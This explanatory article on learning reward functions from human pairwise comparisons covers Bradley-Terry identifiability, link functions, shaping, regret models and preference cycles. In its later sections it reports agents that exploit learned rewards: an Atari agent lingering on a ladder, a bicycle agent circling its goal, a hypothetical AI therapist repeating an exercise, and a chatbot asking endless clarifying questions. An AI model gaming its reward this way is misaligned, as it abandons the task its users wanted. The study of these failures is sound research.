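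With $\beta$ fixed at 1, training yields 2, 1 and 0 in both cases. Sun and colleagues say that the utilities can absorb the noise constant. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2023) takes $\beta$ as given, which is why its theorems seem to fix the scale.

For a single prompt this may not matter much, since the ratios of the gaps are still right. For both judges, the step from C to A is twice the step from C to B. It becomes a problem when judges take more care over some prompts than others. Suppose they read limericks closely, with a $\beta$ of 2, and skim tax answers, with a $\beta$ of 0.5. A fitted gap of 1 then represents a real gap of 0.5 between limericks and a real gap of 2 between tax answers. A developer who reads the fitted gaps as strengths of preference will overstate how much the limericks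 matter to the judges, relative to the tax answers, by a factor of four, even though Bradley-Terry holds exactly within each prompt.

### Poems compared only with poems

Comparisons can place two responses on the same scale only if they link the two, either directly or through a chain of other responses. Suppose A and B are poems, judges choose A over B 73% of the time, and C is a piece of code that no judge has compared with either. Rewards of 1 for A and 0 for B fit the judges' choices, and C can have any reward. If judges then compare B with C and choose B 73% of the time, C's reward must be −1. A's reward is then 2 higher than C's, so the model predicts that judges would choose A over C 88% of the time, even though no judge has compared the two.

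If a developer compared thousands of poems only with other poems, and thousands of programs only with other programs, they could know every gap within each group to several decimal places, but the offset between the groups would still be unknown. In *Generalized Results for the Existence and Consistency of the MLE*, Bong and Rinaldo (2021) mention this case, where the study design rules out comparisons between groups, but exclude it by assumption, as most of the statistical literature does.

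Finite data must also meet the stricter condition that keeps separate scores finite. However we split the items into two groups, at least one item in each group must have beaten an item in the other. Lester Ford proved in 1957 that a unique best fit exists exactly when this condition holds, once a convention has fixed the constant. *Asymptotic comparison of identifying constraints for Bradley-Terry models* (2022) restates the condition using arrows from each winner to the item it beat. We must be able to follow the arrows from any item to any other. If A has beaten B and B has beaten C, with no other results, no arrow leads out of C, so the condition fails. A win for C over A would satisfy it. *The existence of maximum likelihood estimates in the Bradley-Terry model* notes that some fitted probabilities equal 1 when one group has won every comparison against another.

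With unlimited data, the stricter condition is no longer needed. Under Bradley-Terry, the worse response always has some chance of winning, so every pair that judges keep comparing will eventually have arrows in both directions. An unbroken chain of comparisons is then enough.

Reward-modelling data fall far short of even that weaker condition. Judges normally compare responses to the same prompt, so comparisons don't link responses to different prompts, which is why $f(x)$ is free. A typical response also appears in only one comparison, so most groups of linked responses contain just two. Any connection between groups comes from the network. Suppose the reward is a weighted sum of features. Comparisons between poems show how much weight to give rhyme, and comparisons between programs show how much to give passing tests. A feature for "this is code" has the same value on both sides of every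 comparison, so it cancels, and the data allow it any weight.

Pukdee and colleagues propose a measure of connectivity that also applies to neural networks. For two candidate reward functions, the measure takes how much they disagree about the gaps in reward between responses that judges compared, and divides it by how much they disagree about the responses the developer will use the reward on. Connectivity is the smallest such ratio over all pairs of candidates. When it is close to zero, two reward functions can be almost impossible to tell apart in training and still differ a lot in use. If every response simply has its own score, connectivity is zero when the responses fall into groups with no comparisons between them.

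To try it on real data, they trained simple reward models on 10,000 pairs from each of four public data sets and tested them all on UltraFeedback, a broad collection of instruction-following comparisons.

| Training data | Connectivity to the test set (in ten-thousandths) | Learned reward margin | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 0.85 | 10.5 | 74.8% |
| HH-RLHF | 3.3 | 10.8 | 74.0% |
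| UltraFeedback | 9.0 | 11.3 | 82.2% |
| SHP | 15.1 | 8.8 | 78.4% |

The top two data sets lean towards safety questions, and SHP beat both despite its smaller margins, as the theory would predict. But four data sets are very few, and PKU-SafeRLHF did slightly better than HH-RLHF with a quarter of the connectivity. The test labels also came from another reward model, so "accuracy" here means agreement with that model. The artificial data are more informative because the true rewards were known. In those data, low connectivity reliably went with poor accuracy, but high connectivity did not guarantee good accuracy.

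### Where the size of a gap comes from

A perfectly consistent judge always picks the better response. If she prefers A to B and B to C, rewards of 2, 1 and 0 fit her choices, and so do rewards of 100, 1 and 0. Her choices determine the order of the rewards but not the size of the gaps between them.

We can learn more from a judge who sometimes makes mistakes than from one who never does. If she picks A over B 75% of the time and B over C 95% of the time, we can infer that the gap between B and C is larger, because people make more mistakes when two options are close. Skalse and colleagues prove that comparisons with logistic noise contain strictly more information about the reward than noiseless ones. They say this result relies "very heavily on the precise structure of the decision noise", since we have to know how often people make mistakes at each gap size before we can infer the gaps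 from the mistakes.

We can see how much depends on that knowledge by fitting these two percentages with both a logistic link and a normal link (the bell curve Thurstone assumed).

| | Logistic link | Normal link |
|---|---|---|
| Reward of A minus reward of B | 1.10 | 0.67 |
| Reward of B minus reward of C | 2.94 | 1.64 |
| Second gap divided by the first | 2.68 | 2.44 |
| Predicted choice of A over C | 98.3% | 99.0% |

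Both links reproduce the 75% and the 95% exactly and give the same order of responses. The gaps are smaller under the normal link mostly because its unit is different, which is harmless. The difference in the ratio of the gaps is substantive, because it changes how much better B is than C relative to how much better A is than B. Asking judges to compare A with C would in principle show which ratio is right, but the two links' predictions for that comparison are only 0.7 percentage points apart. Even if we knew the first two percentages exactly, we would need about 1,400 comparisons of A with C before that difference was twice the sampling error.

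Developers usually have one judgement per pair instead of 1,400. *ResponseRank* (Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues, 2025) points out that a single choice shows which response someone prefers, but not how strongly. The strength therefore has to come from how the network generalises between comparisons. In effect, the network pools similar pairs to estimate the percentage of judgements that would favour one response, and the logistic curve converts that percentage into a gap between the two responses' scores.

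If the link is unknown, the percentages still show which reward gaps are equal and which are larger, provided that all pairs share the same link and a larger gap always means a higher percentage. In the example, if we set A's reward to 1 and C's to 0 by convention, B's must lie between 0.5 and 1. The logistic link puts it at 0.73 and the normal link at 0.71, but if we don't know the link, any value in that range fits the percentages.

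More responses narrow the range. If the developer finds a response D that loses to B 75% of the time, then A, B and D are evenly spaced whatever the link is. With enough evenly spaced responses, she could measure any other gap in steps and start to work out the link itself. Judges would choose A over D 90% of the time if the link were logistic and 91% if it were normal. Kaufmann and colleagues cite a theoretical result that, under reasonable assumptions, a ranking of comparisons by strength is enough to determine utility up to a linear transformation, which leaves only the zero and the unit arbitrary. Exact percentages under a shared link supply such a ranking. In theory, then, the developer doesn't need to know the link in advance, but she does need a dense set of responses and very accurate percentages. If the link may change from pair to pair, a percentage above 50% probably shows only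 which response has the higher reward.

Hamilton and colleagues give a different reason for using the logistic link. They define a measure of simplicity for comparison models and show that Bradley-Terry is the simplest under plausible constraints. This is a decent reason to use it by default, but it isn't evidence about how judges make mistakes. Sun and colleagues think the exact link is unimportant for choosing good responses, because any increasing transformation of the true reward ranks them in the same order. This holds when picking the best of several known responses to one prompt. When outcomes are uncertain, the size of the gaps between rewards also matters, as when a system must choose between an action that is always mediocre and one that is usually good but occasionally catastrophic.

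### Data that would settle it

More comparisons of the same kind can't remove any of these ambiguities, but other kinds of data can.

| Extra data | What they settle | What stays open |
|---|---|---|
| Comparisons across prompts | the separate constant for each prompt | one overall constant, and the unit |
| A reference item common to all prompts | the zero point | the unit |
| Ratings such as "good" or "bad" | which scores count as acceptable | exact distances between responses |
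| Choices between lotteries | ratios of gaps, whatever the link | the zero and the unit |
| Judgements of which preference is stronger | the order of the gaps, and their ratios if there are enough responses | the zero and the unit |

Comparisons across prompts are the easiest addition. Sun and colleagues see no inherent advantage in comparing only responses to the same prompt, and a judge who compares a limerick with a tax answer links two sets of responses that would otherwise be unconnected. But she needs to know what "better" means for such a pair, or her choice may only reflect a liking for poetry. An instruction like "which response does more of what its user asked for?" might be enough.

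A reference item could be a fixed reply such as "I can't help with that", with its reward set to zero on every prompt. A response then scores 2 if judges choose it over the fixed reply 88% of the time, whether the prompt asks for a limerick or tax advice. This assumes that the fixed reply is equally bad on every prompt, which is false, because refusing to answer someone with chest pain could do far more harm than refusing to write a limerick.

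*Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* describes a reward model that gives each response a probability for every grade on a fixed scale. Ratings of "good", "normal" and "bad" push the probability into the matching part of the scale. Adding these ratings changed the average score on four benchmarks by between −0.3 and +0.7 points, depending on the size of the model. We should expect a small effect if the benchmarks mainly test whether the better response gets the higher score, because ordinary comparisons already supply the order. The ratings are more useful for setting a threshold, provided judges are equally strict across topics.

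For lotteries, offer a judge a choice between B for certain and a gamble that yields A with probability $p$ and C otherwise. If she maximises expected utility, she is indifferent when

$$p = \frac{r_B - r_C}{r_A - r_C}.$$

The logistic fit above implies indifference at 73%, and the normal fit at 71%. Her answer would measure the ratio directly, without assuming anything about how she makes mistakes, although few people could reliably notice a difference of two percentage points in the odds of a gamble over limericks. Kaufmann and colleagues instead rank preferences by strength. One way is to ask people whether they prefer apples to oranges more strongly than they prefer bananas to grapes, but the researchers mostly rely on indirect signs such as response times.

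None of these data would distinguish the careful judge with weak preferences from the careless judge with strong ones, because the data don't fix the scale of each judge's values. To tell them apart, we need something whose value to both judges we already know. Suppose a dollar is worth 1 on each judge's scale. The careful judge, whose gap between A and C is 0.5, would usually accept C instead of A if it came with a dollar, while the careless judge, whose gap is 4, would usually turn it down. Payments could therefore distinguish the judges, but only if a dollar is worth the same to both, which we can't learn from their choices.

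## When judges compare sequences of actions

A judge might watch two recordings of a software agent repairing a program, each 40 steps long, and say that the first is better. A reward model can learn from many such comparisons to assign each recording a total reward, but reinforcement learning usually needs a reward for every step, and the judge hasn't said which steps deserve credit. A total of 2 could mean 0.05 for each step, or 2 for the last step and 0 for the rest.

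A state is the situation the agent is in, and an action is what it does there. Each step takes the agent from a state $s$, through an action $a$, to a next state $s'$, and earns a reward $R(s,a,s')$. The return is the sum of these rewards over a run. Researchers often discount it, which means that later rewards count for less. With a discount factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1, the return of a run $\zeta$ is

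$$G(\zeta) = R(s_0,a_0,s_1) + \gamma R(s_1,a_1,s_2) + \gamma^2 R(s_2,a_2,s_3) + \dots$$

The usual model then applies the Bradley-Terry formula to returns, so a judge picks $\zeta_1$ over $\zeta_2$ with probability $\sigma(G(\zeta_1) - G(\zeta_2))$.

### Potential shaping

Suppose a bug report can be in one of three states: open, diagnosed or closed. From the open state, the agent can close the report with a quick patch, or it can diagnose the fault and then repair it properly. In the diagnosed state, the agent can also waste time rereading the logs. Here are two ways to reward the steps, with a discount factor of 0.5.

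| Step | First reward | Second reward |
|---|---|---|
| Diagnose (open to diagnosed) | 0 | 2 |
| Repair (diagnosed to closed) | 4 | 0 |
| Quick patch (open to closed) | 1 | 1 |
| Reread the logs (diagnosed to diagnosed) | 0 | −2 |

Diagnosing and then repairing has a return of 0 + 0.5 × 4 = 2 under the first reward and 2 + 0.5 × 0 = 2 under the second. The patch has a return of 1 under both, so judges should choose the proper repair 73% of the time in either case. If the agent rereads the logs once before the repair, the return is 1 under both rewards. Comparisons of finished jobs therefore can't show whether the credit belongs to the diagnosis or the repair.

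The second reward comes from the first by potential shaping, which Andrew Ng and colleagues introduced in 1999. Give each state a number $\Phi(s)$, its potential, with zero for any state that ends the job, and let

$$R'(s,a,s') = R(s,a,s') + \gamma\Phi(s') - \Phi(s).$$

In the table, the diagnosed state has a potential of 4 and the others have zero. The agent collects a bonus on entering the diagnosed state and pays it back on leaving. It also pays for staying there, which is why rereading the logs now costs 2. Over $n$ steps the intermediate terms cancel, leaving

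$$G'(\zeta) = G(\zeta) + \gamma^n\Phi(s_n) - \Phi(s_0).$$

When a job is finished, $\Phi(s_n)$ is zero, and two runs from the same starting state share $\Phi(s_0)$, so potential shaping doesn't change the difference between their returns. It also never changes which behaviour is best, so an agent trained perfectly on either reward would diagnose and repair.

### What unlimited comparisons settle

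Shorter recordings can distinguish the two rewards. If both recordings stop after one step, a judge compares a diagnosis with a patch. She should choose the patch 73% of the time under the first reward and 27% of the time under the second.

Skalse and colleagues prove a general version of this. If judges compare all possible fragments of behaviour, with any starting point and any length, their choice percentages determine the reward on every transition that can occur. If judges compare only full runs from the agent's usual starting states, the percentages don't determine the reward on transitions the agent can't reach from those states. Potential shaping also leaves the percentages unchanged, provided every starting state has the same potential. Neither gap matters if the developer wants the best behaviour in the same environment, because shaping doesn't change which behaviour is best and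 the agent never meets the unreachable transitions.

The result for fragments depends on comparisons that few developers could collect. Some compare a single step with an empty recording, whose return of zero fixes the step's reward on an absolute scale. It would be hard for a judge to say whether a second of video is better than no video. The result also requires exact Boltzmann noise, which for pairs means the logistic formula with a known inverse temperature. Because the size of a reward gap is inferred from how often judges err, each comparison must be repeated enough times to measure its percentage exactly.

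Developers usually show judges recordings of equal length. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, point out that adding the same constant to the reward for every step then raises both totals equally, so no choice changes. But the agent's best behaviour can change completely. Suppose an agent loses 1 for each step it takes before reaching its destination. If 2 is added to every step, the agent gains 1 per step instead and does best by never arriving.

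### When the environment changes

Suppose a developer trains an agent in a simulator where releasing a software update always works. Judges never see a release cause an outage, so the reward model can give an outage any reward and still fit their comparisons perfectly. In the real world, 10% of releases cause outages. If a successful release is worth 4, the average release is worth −96.4 when the outage reward is −1,000 and 103.6 when it is +1,000.

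Skalse and colleagues prove a stronger result for data that depend on the reward only through the average result of each action, such as recordings of how an expert behaves. Suppose half the releases in the simulator cause outages. A reward of 4 for success and 0 for an outage averages 2, and so does a reward of −6 for success and 10 for an outage. An expert would act the same way under both. But if 90% of real releases succeed, the averages become 3.6 and −4.4, and an agent with the second reward would avoid releasing anything. In general, if an action's results have different probabilities in the two environments, then for any average we choose, some reward fits the training data perfectly and gives the action that average in the new environment.

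This problem affects comparisons by summed reward less than it affects expert behaviour. Judges see individual successes and outages, so their choices would distinguish 4 and 0 from −6 and 10. With comparison data, the danger is mainly in results that never occurred in training.

The theorem relies on rewards that depend on the next state, $s'$. If the reward depends only on the current state and the action, no reward can be shifted between success and outage, and the ambiguity disappears. But the practical problem remains if people care about the outcome. The developer would learn that a release is worth 2, its average in the simulator, and would keep using 2 where the average is really 3.6.

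### Do judges add up rewards?

So far, we have assumed that the judge adds up the rewards in each clip and ignores everything before and after it. Knox and colleagues doubt that people do this. They consider an agent that loses 1 per step until it reaches its destination. In one clip it takes two steps towards the destination, and in another, two steps away. The rewards in each clip add up to −2, so the usual formula predicts that judges will choose each clip equally often, but most people would surely choose the first.

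They propose that judges compare regret, which is how far each action falls short of the best one available. Let $V^*(s)$ be the highest return the agent can expect from state $s$, and $Q^*(s,a)$ the highest it can expect if it takes action $a$ first. Without discounting, the two models are

$$P(\zeta_1 \text{ chosen}) = \sigma\Big(\sum_{\zeta_1} R - \sum_{\zeta_2} R\Big) \quad\text{(summed reward)},$$

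$$P(\zeta_1 \text{ chosen}) = \sigma\big(\text{regret}(\zeta_2) - \text{regret}(\zeta_1)\big), \qquad \text{regret}(\zeta) = \sum_t \big[V^*(s_t) - Q^*(s_t,a_t)\big].$$

A step in the wrong direction adds 2 to a clip's regret, 1 for the step and 1 for undoing it. The clip that moves away therefore has a regret of 4 and the other has a regret of 0, so the regret formula predicts that judges will choose the clip that moves towards the destination 98% of the time.

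If every action has a predictable result, regret simplifies to

$$\text{regret}(\zeta) = V^*(s_0) - \Big(\sum_{\zeta} R + V^*(s_n)\Big).$$

The judge still counts the rewards in the clip, but she also counts how good the agent's position was at the start and at the end. When both clips start in the same state and run until the task ends, those extra terms cancel and the two models agree.

They can also differ when luck affects the outcome. Someone who buys a lottery ticket and wins has a high summed reward, but buying the ticket was still a bad decision. Knox and colleagues suspect that people can judge either the decision or the outcome, depending on their training and on how the developer asks. Asking people to "choose the better result" might therefore produce a different reward from asking them to "choose the better decision".

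Regret has a theoretical advantage. Knox and colleagues prove that if judges choose by regret and compare every pair of clips of some fixed length, without limit, the fitted reward has the same best behaviour as the true one. A clip has zero regret exactly when every action in it is optimal, and these clips rank highest, so the ranking alone shows which actions are optimal. The reward may not be unique, but the result holds even if judges never make mistakes and the developer doesn't know the discount factor.

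There is no such guarantee with summed reward. Suppose an agent can take a safe option worth 0 or toss a coin, losing 10 on tails and winning a fixed prize on heads. The toss is worth taking if the prize is 11 but not if it is 9. With either prize, a judge who adds up rewards and never errs will rank a win above the safe option and the safe option above a loss. A judge who compares regret will rank both results of the toss above the safe option if the prize is 11 and below it if the prize is 9.

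This advantage comes with a drawback when the environment changes. Regret depends only on the average result of each action, so judges who choose by regret ignore luck and don't reveal how they value the individual outcomes. The strong form of Skalse and colleagues' transfer theorem therefore applies to their choices.

### The delivery experiment

To see which model describes people better, Knox and colleagues recruited subjects through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks. The task involved a delivery van moving around a ten-by-ten grid. Reaching the destination earned $50, hitting a sheep lost $50, and each move cost $1 or $2 depending on the road surface. Coins and roadblocks could add or subtract another dollar. The subjects learned these rules and drove the van themselves, then compared 40 to 50 pairs of short clips of the van. Knox and colleagues removed subjects who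 did badly on a comprehension test or preferred hitting a sheep, which left 1,812 preferences from 50 people.

Because the researchers set the rewards, they could calculate each clip's summed reward and regret exactly. They fitted only a scaling factor for each model and measured the loss on held-out preferences.

| Model | Average loss | Typical probability given to the actual choice |
|---|---|---|
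| Guessing | 0.69 | 50% |
| Summed reward | 0.62 | 54% |
| Regret | 0.57 | 57% |

The last column converts the average loss back into a probability. Regret predicted the choices better, but neither model predicted them very well. Pairs with the same difference in summed reward provide more direct evidence. In these, people still tended to choose the clip in which the van's position improved more, as regret implies but summed reward does not.

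The researchers also fitted rewards to the preferences and calculated the best route under each. With roughly 180 or more preferences, both models led to near-optimal driving. With fewer than about 90, the regret model led to it more often. The comparison somewhat favored summed reward, because the researchers had collected a second batch of clips specifically to help it. Without that batch, summed reward led to worse driving than choosing moves at random.

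The experiment is decent evidence against the view that people simply add up the rewards they see, but weaker evidence for regret as a general account of judgement. Knox and colleagues tested their own proposal on one small task, with subjects who had just learned its exact rewards. Judging by regret also requires recognising the best available action. The researchers made this hard on purpose, but someone reviewing an unfamiliar program may have little idea of the best next step.

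### Mistaking advantage for reward

If judges compare regret and the developer assumes summed reward, training will produce something other than the reward. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward*, work out what it is. Both formulas apply the logistic function to a difference between two sums over steps. A learner that expects rewards in those sums will therefore fit the negative regret of each step and treat it as a reward. Researchers call this quantity the optimal advantage:

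$$A^*(s,a) = Q^*(s,a) - V^*(s).$$

In the bug example, diagnosing and repairing both have an advantage of 0, because they are the best actions available. The quick patch has an advantage of −1 and rereading the logs has one of −2. The agent can safely maximise this reward, because the best action in every state has an advantage of 0 and all others are negative, so it can do no better than take the best action each time. When actions have predictable results, the advantage is the true reward after potential shaping, with $V^*$ as the potential. Using the advantage as the reward can also speed up learning, because the agent doesn't have to wait for the repair to find out that the diagnosis was a good idea.

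The fitted advantage will contain errors, and these can build up when an agent adds it up over many steps. If the errors give a positive total to some loop, a sequence of steps that returns to its starting state, then without discounting the agent does best by repeating that loop forever. If every loop has a negative total, the agent does best by finishing, even if the task is one it should keep doing. Knox and colleagues tested this on 90 small simulated grids, with artificial judges who chose by regret. They compared adding up the fitted advantage over time with taking the action that had the highest fitted advantage in each state. The two methods performed differently in 75 of 1,080 runs, and in 73 of those the sign of the best loop's total correctly predicted which method would do better.

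One partial remedy is to let some clips continue after the task has ended, with every further step worth zero. This gives the learner a fixed value to measure the other steps against. In the simulations, it moved the best fitted advantage in each state closer to zero. Knox and colleagues conclude that confusing advantage with reward isn't ruinous on average, which may explain why the summed-reward method works as well as it does. They also warn that the confusion often leaves an arbitrary bias towards or against finishing the task.

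### Mistaking value for reward

The outcome can be much worse if the learner treats expected future return as reward for the current state. Marklund and Van Roy (2024), in *Choice Between Partial Trajectories*, propose that judges add the rewards in a clip to the return they expect after it ends, so their choices depend partly on their beliefs about the future. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2025), in *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*, study a developer who fits a reward function to such choices as if judges compared only the summed reward in each clip, and who lets the reward depend only on the state.

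If judges compare single steps from the same starting state, and these comparisons link all the states, the fitted reward equals the value of each state, $V^*$, plus a constant. So a state that is only a means to something good gets nearly the same reward as the good thing itself.

The example has three states. The agent starts in a common state, and each attempt to leave it has a small chance of success, say 1%. Success takes the agent to a stepping stone, which has a reward of −1. From there it can stay or move on to the goal, which we can give a reward of 100. After the goal, it returns to the common state. Always moving on earns the highest possible average reward, 0.97 per step. Relative to the common state, the stepping stone has a value of about 97 and the goal about 99.

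An agent that treats those values as rewards will stay on the stepping stone forever, because it gets 97 per step there, compared with an average of about 2 if it keeps moving on to the goal. Its true reward for staying is −1 per step, the lowest average available. A smaller error can have the same effect. If the learner gets every other reward right but gives the stepping stone a reward of 5, staying there earns 5 per step, compared with about 1 for moving on.

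This seems to conflict with Knox and colleagues' finding that advantage is a safe reward, even though the judges could be making identical choices in both cases. When two single steps start in the same state and have predictable results, comparing their regret predicts the same percentages of choices as comparing their reward plus future value. The fitted rewards differ because the developer lets them depend on different things. Advantage depends on both the state and the action, so it can penalise the agent for staying on the stepping stone, whereas a reward that depends only on the state is given again every time the agent stays.

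Marklund and colleagues find that the confusion is dangerous when the agent can't visit the most rewarding states often and can keep returning to a state that is likely to lead to high reward but has a poor reward of its own. They find a real case in a 2018 study of Atari games. In *Montezuma's Revenge*, the agent has to use a ladder on its way to a key. An agent with a learned reward stayed at the top rung because the learned reward was high when the agent was close to success. Developers who write rewards by hand have made the same mistake. In a 1998 experiment, an agent rewarded for steering a bicycle closer to its goal learned to circle the goal without arriving.

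They also imagine an AI therapist for people with obsessive-compulsive disorder, trained on experts' choices between transcripts of professional sessions. Asking a patient to resist handwashing for one minute is a useful early exercise, so the experts prefer transcripts that include it. Once a patient is cured and leaves, the AI receives no more reward. A system that maximised the learned reward might therefore repeat the exercise indefinitely. The developer would presumably notice and fix this, but some other intermediate goal could then cause the same problem.

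### Language models and longer tasks

Most reward models for language models avoid the problem of dividing credit because they score a whole response once. A language model writes its response one word or word fragment at a time, but Knox and colleagues point out that nobody interacts with it while it writes, so the response is a single action. The prompt is the starting state, and the response ends the task. Potential shaping then only subtracts a number that depends on the prompt, and ordinary comparisons already leave such a number undetermined.

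Whether the score is a reward or an advantage also makes little difference, since these too differ only by a number that depends on the prompt. Knox and colleagues think advantage is the more consistent interpretation for chatbots that hold long conversations. Developers train these chatbots as if each reply ended the conversation, which makes sense if the score already includes the reply's effect on later turns.

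The distinction matters if a developer adds up those scores over a conversation. Suppose judges like a clarifying question because it leads to a better answer later. The question's score then includes some of the value of that answer. A chatbot that maximises the total could keep raising it by asking clarifying questions and never answering.

Developers of agents that use tools over dozens of steps can ask judges to compare complete attempts at a task or shorter stretches. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) has simulated judges compare full runs that begin and end in the same state, where summed reward and regret agree if actions have predictable results. With complete attempts, the learner has to work out from a single judgement which of many steps mattered. Shorter stretches make that easier, but the learned reward then also reflects the judges'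 expectations about the future. The evidence on how much harm this does comes mostly from small grids and video games, so the size of the harm in language-model agents is uncertain.

Another approach, in *Reinforcement Learning with Pairwise Preferences in Long-Term Decision Problems* (Colaço Carr, Panangaden and colleagues, 2026), replaces the reward for each step with how strongly a person prefers one combination of state and action to another. It looks for behaviour that does at least as well as any alternative when these preferences are averaged over the whole task. Earlier methods of this kind covered only tasks with a fixed number of steps. The paper proves that, under standard technical conditions, the best behaviour can depend on the current state alone, and that a computer can find it in time polynomial in the number of states and actions.

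Their method still needs preferences about the steps themselves. If a person's preference between two steps reflects what she expects to happen afterwards, averaging would count that future again at every step. In the extreme case, her preferences equal differences in value. The method is then equivalent to using value as the reward, and the agent in the three-state example would still do best by staying on the stepping stone.

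## What the fit converges to when no single reward explains the choices

Sometimes no reward can explain people's choices, even when each response is a single action. Suppose a prompt asks for a wedding toast. Toast A is funny, toast B is sincere, and toast C is a copy of B with a typo that judges notice only when they see B and C side by side. Over a very large number of comparisons, judges choose A over B 55% of the time, A over C 55%, and B over C 90%.

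No three rewards fit these choices, even though the choices seem reasonable. A small majority prefers the funny toast to the sincere one, and nearly everyone prefers the clean copy to the one with the typo. To match the first percentage, A's reward must be 0.20 above B's, and to match the last, B's must be 2.20 above C's. A's reward would then be 2.40 above C's, and judges would have to choose A over C 92% of the time.

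### The cycle test

Write $\ell_{AB}$ for the log odds of choosing A over B. Xing proves that a Bradley-Terry reward exists if and only if the log odds add up to zero around every closed loop of compared responses. For a loop of three, this is the rule about multiplying odds, written in logarithms:

$$\ell_{AB} + \ell_{BC} + \ell_{CA} = 0.$$

The proof assumes that chains of comparisons link all the responses and that no percentage is exactly 0 or 100.

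If rewards exist, the log odds around a loop of three responses sum to $(r_A - r_B) + (r_B - r_C) + (r_C - r_A)$, which is zero. Conversely, if the log odds sum to zero around every loop, we can construct the rewards. We set one response's reward to 0 and define each other response's reward by following a chain of comparisons to it, adding the log odds of each response over the one before. Any two chains to the same response give the same total, because going out along one and back along the other makes a closed loop. Heights work the same way, since a walk that ends where it began goes up as much as it goes down.

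For the toasts, the sum is 0.20 + 2.20 − 0.20, or 2.20, so they fail the test.

Data without loops always pass the test. If the developer had never compared B with C, rewards of 0.20 for A and 0 for the other two would fit perfectly. Reward modelling data usually lack loops because most responses appear in only one comparison. Rankings like those behind InstructGPT do contain loops, but a contractor who puts nine responses in order cannot express a cycle. To run the test properly, a developer would have to collect loops deliberately, with many judgements of each pair. *Minimax Hypothesis Testing for the Bradley-Terry-Luce Model* (2024) develops a formal test of whether a set of comparisons fits the model.

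### Cycles and milder failures

A single reward most obviously fails to explain the choices when the preferences form a cycle. Suppose brief beats funny, funny beats thorough, and thorough beats brief, each 70% of the time. The log odds around this cycle add up to 2.54, and no set of scores could rank the three in an order that agrees with every majority.

The toasts have no cycle, since the order A, B, C agrees with all three majorities. Only the sizes of the percentages are inconsistent, yet the sum of 2.20 is almost as far from zero as the cycle's sum. Another link function wouldn't help. If judges choose A equally often over B and over C, any formula based on reward differences must give B and C the same reward and predict a 50–50 split between them.

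This can happen even when each judge is perfectly consistent. Suppose 50% of the judges rank the toasts A, B, C; 40% rank them B, C, A; 5% rank them A, C, B; and 5% rank them C, B, A. Together, their choices produce exactly the percentages above.

Judges who each rank the options consistently can also produce a majority cycle, but the three percentages can't average more than 66.7%, because any single ranking agrees with at most two of the three preferences in the cycle. If all three are 70%, at least a tenth of the judges must have cyclic preferences themselves. A judge can end up with cyclic preferences by comparing options on several features and choosing whichever is better on most. Colaço Carr and colleagues take this example from a 1954 paper by the mathematician Kenneth May and apply it to robots judged on position, speed and stability. The first robot can beat the second on position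 and speed, the second can beat the third on position and stability, and the third can beat the first on speed and stability.

### What training returns

Training returns a reward whether or not the choices pass the cycle test. Pukdee and colleagues work out which one. For a given pair, let $p$ be the true probability that judges choose the first response and $q$ the probability that the fitted rewards imply. The Kullback-Leibler divergence measures how badly $q$ describes $p$:

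$$D(p \,\|\, q) = p \log\frac{p}{q} + (1-p)\log\frac{1-p}{1-q}.$$

The divergence is zero when the two agree and grows quickly when $q$ is close to 0% or 100% and wrong. Pukdee and colleagues prove that the Bradley-Terry loss equals a constant plus the average of this divergence over all pairs, weighted by how often judges see each pair (the comparison distribution). With unlimited data, training therefore finds the set of Bradley-Terry percentages closest to the true ones, which mathematicians call a projection. The reward that produces those percentages is the best-fitting reward. A pair that judges never see has no weight, so its percentage can be wrong without increasing the loss.

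We can get a more concrete description by asking when the loss stops falling. Let $w_{ij}$ be the share of comparisons between responses $i$ and $j$, and $p_{ij}$ the true probability that judges choose $i$. The loss is

$$-\sum_{\text{pairs}} w_{ij}\Big[p_{ij}\log\sigma(r_i-r_j) + (1-p_{ij})\log\sigma(r_j-r_i)\Big].$$

The slope of $\log\sigma(t)$ is $1-\sigma(t)$. Raising $r_i$ slightly therefore changes the loss at a rate of $\sum_j w_{ij}\,[\sigma(r_i-r_j) - p_{ij}]$. At the minimum this rate is zero for every response, which gives the balance condition:

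$$\sum_j w_{ij}\,\sigma(r_i-r_j) = \sum_j w_{ij}\,p_{ij}.$$

The left side is the share of all comparisons that the model predicts response $i$ will win, and the right side is the share it actually wins. Training makes these shares equal, but the predicted win rates for individual pairs can still be wrong. The condition holds if the network is flexible enough to give every response its own score. If the reward is a weighted sum of features, the same derivation gives a condition for each feature instead. For example, if length is a feature, the model correctly predicts how much longer the winners are than the losers on average.

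### The same judges, two rewards

Suppose judges compare each pair of toasts 100 times. A wins 55 comparisons against B and 55 against C, for a total of 110. B wins 45 against A and 90 against C, for a total of 135. C wins the remaining 55. When all pairs are equally common, a response with a higher reward has more predicted wins, so the balance condition puts the rewards in the same order as the totals. B therefore gets the highest reward, although most judges prefer A to B and most prefer A to C.

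| | Judges' choices | Fit with all pairs equally common | Fit with A against B ten times as common |
|---|---|---|---|
| A over B | 55% | 41% | 53% |
| A over C | 55% | 69% | 74% |
| B over C | 90% | 76% | 71% |
| Rewards of A, B and C | none fit | 0.80, 1.16, 0 | 1.03, 0.91, 0 |

B gets most of its reward from beating a worse copy of itself. Every percentage in the first fit is off by 14 points. The model gives A too few wins against B and too many against C, and these errors cancel in A's total. The average divergence is 0.049, and it would be at least 0.056 if we required A's reward to be no lower than B's.

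If judges compare A with B much more often than the other pairs, that pair dominates the average and A ranks first. If A and B had equal rewards, the model would give each a 72.5% chance of beating C, halfway between their actual rates of 55% and 90%. A would then win 17.5 points less often against C than predicted and 5 points more often against B. These errors balance when judges compare A with B 3.5 times as often as A with C. Above that ratio, A ranks first.

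So two companies could hire the same judges, show them the same three toasts, fit the same model with unlimited data, and still train their assistants to write different toasts, because their software selected the pairs differently.

B could be the right winner for the mix of judges described above, since 45% put A last and only 5% put B last. But Xing gives a version in which the reversal is clearly a mistake. The deliberative rewards of A, B and C are 2, 1 and 0, and judges usually prefer the better response in every pair. They choose A over B and A over C about 60% of the time, but B over C about 88% of the time, because they notice that difference much more easily. As a result, the fit puts B first.

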